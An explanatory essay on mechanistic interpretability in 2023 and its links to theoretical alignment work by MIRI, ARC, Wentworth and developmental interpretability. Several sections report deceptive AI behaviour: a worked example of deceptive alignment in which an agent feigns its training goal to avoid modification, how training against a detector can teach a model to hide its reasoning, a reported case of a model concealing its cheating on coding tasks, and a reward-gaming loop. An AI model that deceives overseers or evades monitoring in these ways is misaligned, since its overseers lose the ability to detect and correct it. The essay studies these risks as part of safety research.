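# Mechanistic interpretability in 2023 and its relation to theoretical work on AI alignment

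## What it means to look inside a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the internal parts and computations that cause it. The field got its name in 2020. Around 2023 it drew in many people who worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. These people had come to alignment through theoretical arguments about how advanced AI might behave.

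A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the form of the function and write the procedure that trains it. For a language model, the procedure feeds in a piece of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over billions of words. Nobody picks the final weights, and nothing in the procedure favours weights that a person could understand. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

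Anyone can download and print the 117 million weights of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The network is opaque in roughly the way a compiled program is, with every instruction present but without the names and comments that would explain what the instructions are for. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) used this comparison to define the field as an attempt to recover the equivalent of readable source code from a network. The comparison assumes that there is something like source code to recover, although a network, unlike a compiled program, never had any. In a conference talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) calls this assumption the core hypothesis of the field. It holds that models learn algorithms that people can comprehend, even though training does not reward legibility.

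### From a sentence to a prediction

Most language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Suppose GPT-2 small receives the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict what comes next. The software splits the text into tokens, which here are the eight words and the full stop. It then looks up each token in a table of weights, the embedding, and gets a list of 768 numbers. That list is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each adds to the stream twice.

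The first addition comes from attention heads, twelve per layer, which move information from earlier word positions to later ones. Each head multiplies the residual stream by its own weight matrices to get three short vectors at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update position $i$, the head compares the query there with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the results into proportions that sum to one:

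$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, 64 in GPT-2 small. The head then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that the head performs two separable operations. Queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what the head moves.

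The second addition comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the 768 numbers by a weight matrix to get 3,072, passes each of these through a nonlinear function that pushes most negative values towards zero, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get 768 numbers again. Each of the 3,072 units in the middle is a neuron.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. In this example, "sat" should get a high probability. The numbers computed along the way, including the queries, neuron values and logits, are called activations. They depend on the input, whereas the weights are fixed after training.

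Since each stage only adds to the stream, the final state is a plain sum:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $\ell$ added. This is very convenient for a researcher, who can split the logit for "sat" into a contribution from each component (approximately, because the network also rescales the stream between stages). It is only a start, though. A head in layer nine works on whatever the first eight layers wrote, so knowing that it contributed a lot still leaves open how it came to do so.

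### Features, circuits and a neuron for cats and cars

The vocabulary for the larger units comes from work on images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, neuron by neuron, and proposed that its basic units are features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. It is often taken to be a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and the simplest case is a single neuron. They found neurons that responded to curves at one orientation and others that responded to dogs' heads from any angle.

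A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a particular computation. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars, and the weights leading into it show that it adds up evidence for windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. These weights are meaningless as a list of numbers, but they can be interpreted once one knows which features they connect.

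Some neurons are harder to interpret. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cats' legs. When Olah and colleagues generated images to excite it as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car bodies, with no common quality that might explain the combination. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to reading circuits, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for twenty-five possible relations. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks save space by spreading features over shared neurons, an idea they called superposition.

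### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Calling a neuron a curve detector because it fires for curves is a causal claim that needs to be tested. Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic analysis to examine the network's internals and establish cause and effect by intervening on them. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the researcher deletes a component, or replaces its output with an average, and measures what the network can no longer do. In activation patching, the replacement value comes from a run on another input. Olah and colleagues say that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They also used their theory of curve detectors to set all the weights by hand, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

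The older and more common ways of explaining a network don't meet this standard, and most aren't meant to. A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most affect the output, usually by calculating how much a small change to each pixel or word would change the output. For the sentence about the cat, it would probably highlight the earlier "cat sat", which is useful to know, but it wouldn't show the steps that lead from those words to the prediction. Barez and colleagues also point to a 2018 finding by Julius Adebayo and others that some of these methods are insensitive to the network's weights, which is a problem for methods meant to explain the network.

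Behavioural tests use only a network's inputs and outputs, and different computations can produce the same outputs. One network might predict "sat" after "cat" because "cat sat" appeared earlier in the text, and another because the phrase is common in English. Both would give the same answer on that text. A test that repeats a string of nonsense could distinguish them, so behavioural evidence can help answer questions about mechanism. But the tester has to think of the right test, and a finite set of tests never covers every input.

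*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) places another family of methods between these and the mechanistic ones. In this family, researchers start with a concept that people already have, such as honesty, and look for it in the activations. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues would count the work as mechanistic once the researcher alters the activations along the direction the probe found and the output changes accordingly.

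### Induction heads

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while at OpenAI, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024). Interpretability at the time mostly meant saliency maps for image classifiers, and Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from them. The term came into public use with the Circuits thread, a series of articles that began with *Zoom In* in March 2020. Several contributors then moved to the AI company Anthropic, and in December 2021 they turned to transformers.

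Elhage and colleagues began with models far simpler than any in use, with no MLPs and at most two layers of attention. With no attention layers, a transformer can predict only from the current token, so it learns which tokens tend to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). With one layer, an attention head can also use an earlier token to make particular continuations more likely. With two layers, heads in the second can use the output of heads in the first, and this produced something more like an algorithm, which the researchers named the induction head.

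The string ABABA shows how it works. The task is to predict what follows the final A.

1. At every position, a head in the first layer copies in the identity of the token just before. The stream at each B now also carries the information "preceded by A".
2. At the final A, a head in the second layer forms its query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the "preceded by" information, so the query matches at both Bs.
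3. The second head copies the token it finds there into the stream at the final A, which raises the logit for B.

The same steps lead from the second "cat" to "sat". They require two layers, because the keys in step 2 depend on what step 1 wrote. The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it should work on gibberish. Elhage and colleagues tested this on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended where the theory predicted.

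Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier parts of its input. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Across 34 transformers, the gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change until the researchers modified the architecture so that a single layer could do what induction heads do. In-context learning then appeared in those models too.

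Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the timing could still have a common cause. Models may first learn to combine layers at this point, with induction heads as one result among several. Ablation is better evidence, because removing the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models and rated the evidence there as correlational.

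*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) showed that this caution was justified. Yin and Steinhardt ran ablations on twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. Unlike the 2022 work, they measured whether a model can pick up a task from ten worked examples in its prompt. This ability depended mainly on another type of head, whose output encodes the task as a whole. Because the two types overlap somewhat in behaviour, they removed induction heads while sparing the strongest task-encoding heads. In models above a billion weights, this did about as little damage as removing heads at random. On the 2022 measure, induction heads still mattered more than task-encoding heads in models above 345 million weights. The account of what an induction head does has therefore held up, but the broader claim that induction heads explain in-context learning fails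 on the most common meaning of the term.

### The researchers who were already there

By the time the Circuits researchers moved from images to language, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been publishing analyses of linguistic structure inside neural networks since at least 2016. In 2018 they founded BlackboxNLP, a workshop for such work. They trained probes, mapped attention patterns, and looked for neurons that tracked syntax or sentiment. They had also found ways these methods can fail. For example, some probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones.

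The newcomers often knew little of this. Many came from outside NLP or machine learning, drawn by the argument that AI might endanger humanity. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers until mid-2023. Some argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up AI development. NLP researchers complained publicly that the new field was rediscovering their methods, and in 2023 Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The complaint was largely fair about methods. For example, a popular guide by Neel Nanda, who had worked on the Anthropic papers, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to two NLP papers from 2020. The newcomers had a stronger claim to originality with induction heads, because they explained how two attention heads work together,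 while earlier work had mostly described heads one at a time.

One result of the split is that "mechanistic" now has four meanings, which Saphra and Wiegreffe set out as two technical and two cultural ones:

| Sense | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
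| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that formed around the term |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research on AI |

The two conditions that Barez and colleagues set in 2026 amount to the narrow technical sense. Some researchers want an even narrower sense that requires a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, even induction heads are only part of an explanation.

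### The position in January 2023

By the end of 2022 the field was small, but researchers at several organisations were working in it. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) summarised discussions among researchers at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and at Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, as well as some independent researchers. In late December, Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* began a series of posts that sorted open problems for beginners by topic, including toy language models, circuits in real models, networks trained on algorithmic problems, and superposition.

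Ablation and patching require the weights, which limited what people could study. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, a model with 96 layers, but did not release the weights. Researchers outside the large companies mostly used toy models they had trained themselves or the GPT-2 family, whose largest model has 1.6 billion weights, 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. Pythia and Llama 2, the other models in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison, came out later in 2023.

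Researchers used ablation, activation patching, linear probes, and, in very small models, direct reading of the weights. They also used the logit lens, a 2020 technique that applies the network's final matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer to show which token the network would predict if it stopped there. No one had a general method for reading MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the weights in GPT-2 small's layers. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their 2021 work because they had had much less success with them, and called this a major weakness. In June 2022, Anthropic reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread that a different nonlinear function made a larger share of neurons understandable, but using it meant training a new model, so it did not help with existing ones.

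## The case for theory first

The tools available in January 2023 mostly required researchers to know what they were looking for. Olah and colleagues could recognise a car detector because they already knew what a car looks like. Many alignment theorists doubted that this approach would work for the mechanisms that worried them, because nobody could say what a goal or a deceptive plan would look like in a set of weights. They thought the field needed to develop concepts before taking more measurements.

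### How a network could acquire its own objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest statement of the argument behind this view. It starts by defining an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. Under this definition, two systems can behave identically even if only one is an optimizer.

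Training is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that score well on the objective the programmers wrote. One would usually expect the result to be a network of useful rules of thumb. But training might also produce a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for actions that serve an objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) This second objective may differ from the one the network was trained on, because it is whatever happened to produce good scores rather than something the programmers wrote.

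Why would training favour a network that searches? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose the environment contains $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own policy, and training has a total of $P$ bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search for itself costs $f(x)$. Training must spread what remains over all $N$ situations, while the network can apply its own search in full to whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets

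$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As $N$ grows, only the first term shrinks, so a varied environment favours search. Simplicity may favour it too, because a program that can solve any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze.

This shows only that search would be useful, not that training will find it. Training moves by small improvements, and a search routine may need most of its parts in place before it improves anything. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that a penalty on running time would push training towards rules of thumb rather than search.

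The next step in the argument is that, if a network does search, its good behaviour in training can't show which objective it has. Imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It would earn the same reward in all of these mazes whether its objective was to reach the door or to reach something red. Only a maze with a blue door would tell the two objectives apart. Or imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later and is the only way to turn it on. An agent that maximizes light and an agent that maximizes button presses will both press the button as often as they can.

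### Good behaviour as a strategy

More varied tests would help with doors and lamps, but they may not help if the network can distinguish training from what comes afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs through a three-by-three grid five times. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many of the five runs as possible. The agent knows how the setup works. Training can change it only after the first two runs, and if it goes to B in either of them, it will seek A from then on.

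An agent whose objective is to reach B gets there only once if it goes straight there, because training then changes its objective. If it goes to A in the first two runs, training doesn't change its objective, and it can go to B in the remaining three. Its wrong objective therefore leads it to a perfect training record. This is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal of its own.

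The example assumes all the conditions that make the strategy work. A real model would need an objective that extends across changes to its weights, some grasp of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Hubinger and colleagues argued that each of these was possible but did not claim that all were likely, and they wrote that the systems of 2019 certainly did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers.

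If the argument is right, though, behavioural tests miss the most dangerous cases, and researchers have to look inside the network. The paper defines optimizers by their internal structure but concedes that no general and precise definition exists. The core of the case for theory first is that, without such a definition, it would be hard to tell whether a given network is an optimizer, even with better tools.

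### MIRI and the problem of training against a detector

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had supported the 2019 work, took the most pessimistic position. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky listed the reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He complains that pictures of where a transformer's attention goes don't help anyone who needs to know whether the model is planning to kill them. He also argues that even if researchers could clearly see that it was, they still wouldn't know how to build a model that wasn't.

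Yudkowsky's point 27 is the objection that interpretability researchers have had to take most seriously. Suppose a lab has a detector for "unaligned thoughts" and trains a model to avoid setting it off. Training can lower the alarm rate either by removing the computation that triggers the detector or by changing it into a form the detector misses. If the computation helps the model score well on its main task, the second way keeps that benefit. Yudkowsky concludes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Hubinger and colleagues had raised a similar worry in 2019 about selecting networks by their internals. They noted that this might require training to be better at finding problems than the network is at hiding them.

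An experiment at OpenAI, published in March 2025, showed the effect in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. When researchers penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat on programming tasks, it kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. Written reasoning may be easier to disguise than activations, but the same argument applies to both. The objection is much weaker for a detector that the lab keeps out of training and uses only as a check. It still applies to some extent, because a lab that discards every model that fails and tries again is also selecting for models that pass. But choosing the best of ten models provides only about three bits of selection, far less than a penalty that adjusts every weight at every step.

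Points 29 and 33 describe limits on interpretability that apply even when nobody trains a model against interpretability tools. According to point 29, people can't tell whether an output, such as a plan, will have good consequences by inspecting it, because the consequences depend on a world they only partly understand. Point 33 is that an AI's concepts are "utterly alien", so even a transparent network would contain little that people could translate. Curve detectors and induction heads are evidence against the strongest version of that claim, but they are simple parts of small networks, and Yudkowsky is concerned with systems that outthink people.

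Nate Soares, then also at MIRI, took a more favorable view of the field. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he calls mechanistic interpretability an important foundation stone for a future science of artificial minds. One of the three obstacles is that understanding AI probably makes it more capable before it makes it safer. Another is that officials can't tell real solutions from fake ones without such a science. Soares writes that researchers with real understanding would write small programs by hand that do what previously only training could achieve, and would predict strange failures before seeing them. Olah and colleagues met the first of these standards on a very small scale when they built curve detectors by setting weights by hand.

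The remaining obstacle is that a theory of cognition would eventually have to work on the first attempt that matters. Soares compares this to making someone mock dictator of a town to learn whether they would abuse real power over a country. Someone who commands an army has different options, so any inference from the mock test is only as good as one's theory of the person. Even a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, as Newtonian mechanics would for a spacecraft near the speed of light despite centuries of excellent predictions.

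MIRI's leaders therefore wanted interpretability to produce a science of minds but did not expect it to do so in time. In his essay, Soares already favoured stopping AI development over pausing it to do more alignment research. MIRI has since put most of its effort into policy and public communication, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt.

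### ARC and explanations for machines to check

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 to look for alignment methods that would work even in the worst case. That December, ARC published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even where people couldn't check. The standard example is a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. It predicts the same footage of a diamond in its place when the diamond is there and when a thief has stolen it and tampered with the cameras. The model's internal state may differ between the two cases, but a person who labels training examples from the footage will label both "safe".

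In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano suggested a way around having to find the model's concept of a diamond. Researchers would start from a set $D$ of cases in which they are confident that the diamond stayed put, and find an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond in those cases. Let $f(x)$ measure how strongly the model predicts a diamond for input $x$. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the difference

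$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$$

the normal explanation accounts for. If the diamond appears on camera for some other reason, the method should raise an alarm. Christiano hoped that this would catch deceptive alignment too. During training, a deceptive model's answers would vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stayed fixed. When it turned on its operators, the answers would vary for strategic reasons. The detector wouldn't need a description of betrayal, only of normal operation.

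This requires a precise notion of "explanation". A proof about a large network is out of the question, and a thousand sampled inputs show that a pattern holds without showing why. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, looked for something in between, which they called heuristic arguments. Mathematicians use them to estimate the number of twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability of about $1/\ln N$. If one treats "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent, the estimate is

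$$N \cdot \frac{1}{\ln N} \cdot \frac{1}{\ln N} = \frac{N}{(\ln N)^2}$$

The estimate can be corrected. For example, if $x$ is an odd prime then $x+2$ is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The uncorrected reasoning gives the same estimate for pairs $x$ and $x+1$, where it is far too high because one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments, returns a best guess, and revises it sensibly when given another argument. They listed six properties the algorithm should have, but knew of none that had all six.

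Eric Neyman described how this would apply to a network in a talk, *Heuristic Arguments*. One first finds an argument for why the model does well on the trusted inputs, in terms of certain features of its activations (a simple one might be the product of three activations). One then uses only those features to predict how well the model does on the new input. If the model does better than predicted, it is succeeding there for some other reason. Unlike the circuits work, which produces an account that people can read, this method doesn't require the features to make sense to a person.

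ARC still had a use for interpretability research, and Christiano proposed tasks that could show its value. In one, a character in a story gets a factual question wrong, and the researcher has to tell whether the model doesn't know the answer or represents the character as not knowing it. In another, the researcher has to recognise the inputs that trigger a backdoor planted in a model.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identified finding explanations as the main technical risk, and the problem is still unsolved. Some anomaly detectors work without such explanations. The experiments in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) used language models trained to behave normally in some contexts and anomalously in others. Detectors trained on easy, trusted examples separated normal from anomalous behavior very well on some tasks, but not reliably enough for high-stakes use.

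ARC has moved from eliciting latent knowledge to a more basic problem, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account. It now works on what it calls the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that for any type of network there is a way to estimate its average behaviour from its weights that does at least as well as running it on random inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) established a case of this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their algorithm starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates an approximate distribution of the activations layer by layer. For a network of width $n$ and a small enough target error $\varepsilon$, its running time grows as $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm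 was in some cases more than a hundred times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Its advantage was greatest for rare events, which matters because a model that fails catastrophically once in a billion inputs will look safe in any sample a lab could practically run.

These networks have random weights, however, so they contain no learned mechanism to explain. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case in which learned structure improves such an estimate. Mechanistic anomaly detection is mostly on hold because nobody has managed to state it as a well-defined conjecture. ARC now plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

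That is training against a detector, the risk described in point 27. Winer answers that the estimator should never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC also expects to need to monitor training as it happens, because someone could in principle scramble a finished network so thoroughly that no feasible analysis would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do.

### Wentworth and the concepts a network might share with people

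John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has pursued a hypothesis that in effect contradicts point 33. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different learners, including people and neural networks, tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts, because the structure of the world makes some summaries useful to almost anyone. If this is true, a network that models people well may contain something close to the human concept of what a user intends.

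A coin of unknown bias shows what Wentworth means by a natural concept. Take two long runs of flips, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and let $\Lambda$ be the bias. Once one knows the bias, the first run provides no further information about the second:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

One can also estimate the bias accurately from either run alone. A variable that meets both conditions captures everything the parts have in common and can be inferred from any one of them, so it is a good candidate for a concept that two observers would both find.

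Alignment researchers kept proposing overcomplicated schemes and adding that the schemes would work better with good interpretability tools. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) argued that tools that good would make the schemes unnecessary. Researchers could instead find the network's internal search process and the place where it reads its objective, find the network's own representation of a suitable target, and write that representation into that place. Wentworth called this retargeting the search. It relies on the mesa-optimizer, which the 2019 argument treats as the threat, to make alignment possible.

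This depends heavily on whether the network stores its objective separately from the rest of its computation. Training only ever has to serve one objective, so it may spread that objective across thousands of specialised shortcuts and leave nothing separate to overwrite. It also isn't obvious that someone with complete access to an adult's brain could retarget that person's search. The plan needs nearly complete understanding before it yields anything, whereas a monitoring scheme can make some use of a single informative neuron. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, dismissed control through a model's internal representations as a new form of prompt engineering or fine-tuning. In a later review of the essay, Charbel-Raphaël called that overconfident, because methods that alter activations had turned out to be more promising than expected.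 Those methods change what a model does without locating a search, so they support internal control in general more than Wentworth's version of it.

The theory has advanced further than the plan. In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell published a theorem about two agents that make the same predictions but may use different internal variables. If one agent's variable meets the two conditions in the coin example, it can be computed from the other agent's variables, and the result holds approximately when the conditions do. This gives researchers a reason to expect that some concepts can be translated. The theorem doesn't identify which activations to translate, or establish whether "what the user intends" is one of those concepts.

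### Singular learning theory and the stages of training

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms during training instead of starting with the finished network. Its founders, including Jesse Hoogland and the mathematician Daniel Murfet, hoped in 2023 to detect when a network reorganises itself, so that researchers would know when and where to look for new mechanisms. They took their mathematics from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights give the same function.

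The central quantity is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. It measures how quickly the region of nearly equally good weights around a solution shrinks as the allowed loss (prediction error) decreases. Ignoring some finer terms, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. For a model with two weights and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, this region is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is only $w_1^2$, the second weight doesn't matter, so the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. A solution with a lower coefficient needs less precision in its weights, and in this sense it is simpler.

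For Bayesian learning from $n$ examples, Watanabe's theory predicts that the learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is the loss per example. With little data, a crude but simple solution can win. A more accurate and more complex one takes over when its advantage in the first term outweighs its cost in the second. Since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, this will happen eventually, and the theory predicts a fairly sudden switch.

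Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau, Murfet and others tested this in 2023 on a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions. With two dimensions, some solutions arrange the features as the corners of a regular polygon. The researchers calculated the loss of these arrangements and studied their learning coefficients. Bayesian learning switched between polygons as the amount of data grew, in line with the theory. The theory doesn't guarantee anything about ordinary training, which isn't Bayesian, but ordinary training also tended to move from arrangements with high loss and a low coefficient to ones with lower loss and a higher coefficient.

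In 2025, people still disagreed about whether this extends to large models. In the comments on Vaintrob (2025), *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob reported that the coefficient had very precisely matched the known complexity of networks trained on modular addition. A commenter replied that the estimates for deeper nonlinear networks looked promising but weren't yet robust, and that it was unclear whether the cause was the sampling method or something more fundamental. Even a perfect estimate would only measure complexity. Researchers could use it to detect that a model had just acquired some new structure, but they would still have to find out what the structure was for.

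### Whether one can recognise danger without a theory of it

Induction heads are an obvious counterexample to the strong version of the theorists' claim. Elhage and colleagues formed the concept only after they had found the mechanism, but they could check it at once because induction heads act whenever a text repeats itself. A deceptively aligned model would not show the corresponding behaviour until it was too late to use as a check. A researcher might find the relevant circuit and accurately describe it as a component that predicts how people will react, without recognising its role in deception.

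ARC's work gives another reason to doubt the claim. If anomaly detection can work, researchers need a theory of explanation but not a theory of deception. The 2025 detectors worked on some tasks even without a theory of explanation, but there was no account of where they would fail, which a theory ought to supply.

Empirically minded researchers object more broadly that concepts usually come from studying the thing itself. Richard Ngo, replying to Charbel-Raphaël, wrote that alignment researchers reason too much backwards from the end state they want and too little forwards from investigations that give useful feedback. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. One commenter on Soares's essay cited the Wright brothers, who found that much of the accepted aerodynamic theory was wrong, collected their own measurements, and solved the problem of control once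 they had gliders good enough to study it with.

The same commenter gave a small example from AI, in which one model was rewarded whenever a second model answered "yes" to a question about the first model's text. A "yes" in the text made the second model more likely to answer "yes", so the first model became more agreeable, then began its sentences with "yes", and finally wrote only "yes". The commenter found the problem by building the system, and could then compare four ways of fixing it.

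Defenders of Soares answered that people understood flight far better in 1903 than anyone understands language models now, and that machine learning is closer to ancient medicine because it has a few recent rules of thumb and no explanation of why they work. The "yes" failure was also easy to see in the output. The disagreement is therefore about whether dangerous mechanisms will appear first in weaker models, in a form similar enough to study. If they do, experiments can supply the missing concepts, much as they did for induction heads. Yudkowsky expects that many will not. If he is right, a long record of successful experiments could be as misleading as the record of Newtonian mechanics.

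Vaintrob addresses the more extreme worry that a network's workings could be hidden from any possible tool. This is possible in principle, because cryptography allows programs that no feasible analysis can decipher. But gradient descent has to reach a network through many small improvements, so the algorithms it finds are unlikely to be nearly that well hidden. Similarly, no method can verify every possible program, yet engineers have verified working operating-system code. Vaintrob also expects that even rather arbitrary ways of decomposing a network will tend to lead eventually to the right concepts, as they did in physics, but grants that very capable AI may well arrive before then.

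## The case for taking networks apart

Vaintrob's optimism about decomposing networks is close to the working assumption of the people who built the field. They also argue against starting from concepts, because a researcher who looks for a concept will usually find it, whether or not the network uses it. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives the example of an image classifier with a dog-head detector. The layer before the detector contains separate features for snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe on that layer will predict dog heads very accurately, because those features together almost always mean a dog's head. The researcher may then wrongly report that this earlier layer contains a dog-head detector. Someone searching a language model for deception, a much vaguer concept, could make the same mistake.

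Olah prefers to start with single features and the weights between them, and admits that this is a strange choice for people whose questions are about a model's overall behaviour. But a claim about a small enough circuit is a claim about a few numbers, so researchers can settle it mathematically. Programmers rarely read machine code, but they can check a claim about a program against it, and Olah wants circuits to play the same role for claims about networks. The disadvantage is that such claims cover very little, since even a complete account of how one neuron detects cars is far from an account of how a model will behave when nobody is monitoring it.

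### Whether small results add up

A large language model has millions of neurons and probably many more features. Nobody could study them one at a time, so the approach will work only if the features have some organisation. Olah's best evidence that they do is that many belong to families. Curve detectors, for example, differ mainly in orientation, and the weights that connect them vary with orientation in the same regular way, so a researcher who understands one understands most of the others. Anthropic also found a simple family in language models, made up of neurons that each respond to a particular word in a particular language. Features may also recur across networks, and if they do, much of what researchers learn about one model will apply to the next.

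Circuits can sometimes explain what people have noticed at a larger scale. Researchers had found a bump in the curve showing how prediction error falls as training computation increases. The bump appeared where the best models went from one layer to two. Induction heads require two layers, and Olah thinks they are the likely cause. Most of the evidence for larger structure, however, comes from image classifiers. Olah expected to find such structure in language models too, but acknowledged that superposition had made the search much harder.

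Olah also had a reply to the prediction that an advanced AI's concepts would be alien. According to Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Olah expected networks to become easier to understand as they improved, at least for a while. He thought a weak network lacks the capacity to represent the concepts it needs and relies on confused substitutes. InceptionV1, for example, has clearer features than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier. Olah guessed that this trend would continue up to roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become unfamiliar. This guess extrapolates a long way from image classifiers. If it is right, Yudkowsky's point still holds for systems far more capable than people, but researchers have a period in which to work on less capable ones.

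### Experiment before theory

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) made the preference for experiment a company strategy. Anthropic argued that rapid scientific progress needs constant contact with the object of study, and that the range of possible AI systems and failures is too large to explore by theory alone. It gave an example from machine learning, where theory had led researchers to focus on the wrong problem. They had long assumed that networks might fail to learn because they would get stuck in local minima, settings of the weights that no small change improves. But they were surprised by adversarial examples, inputs with tiny alterations that make a network fail.

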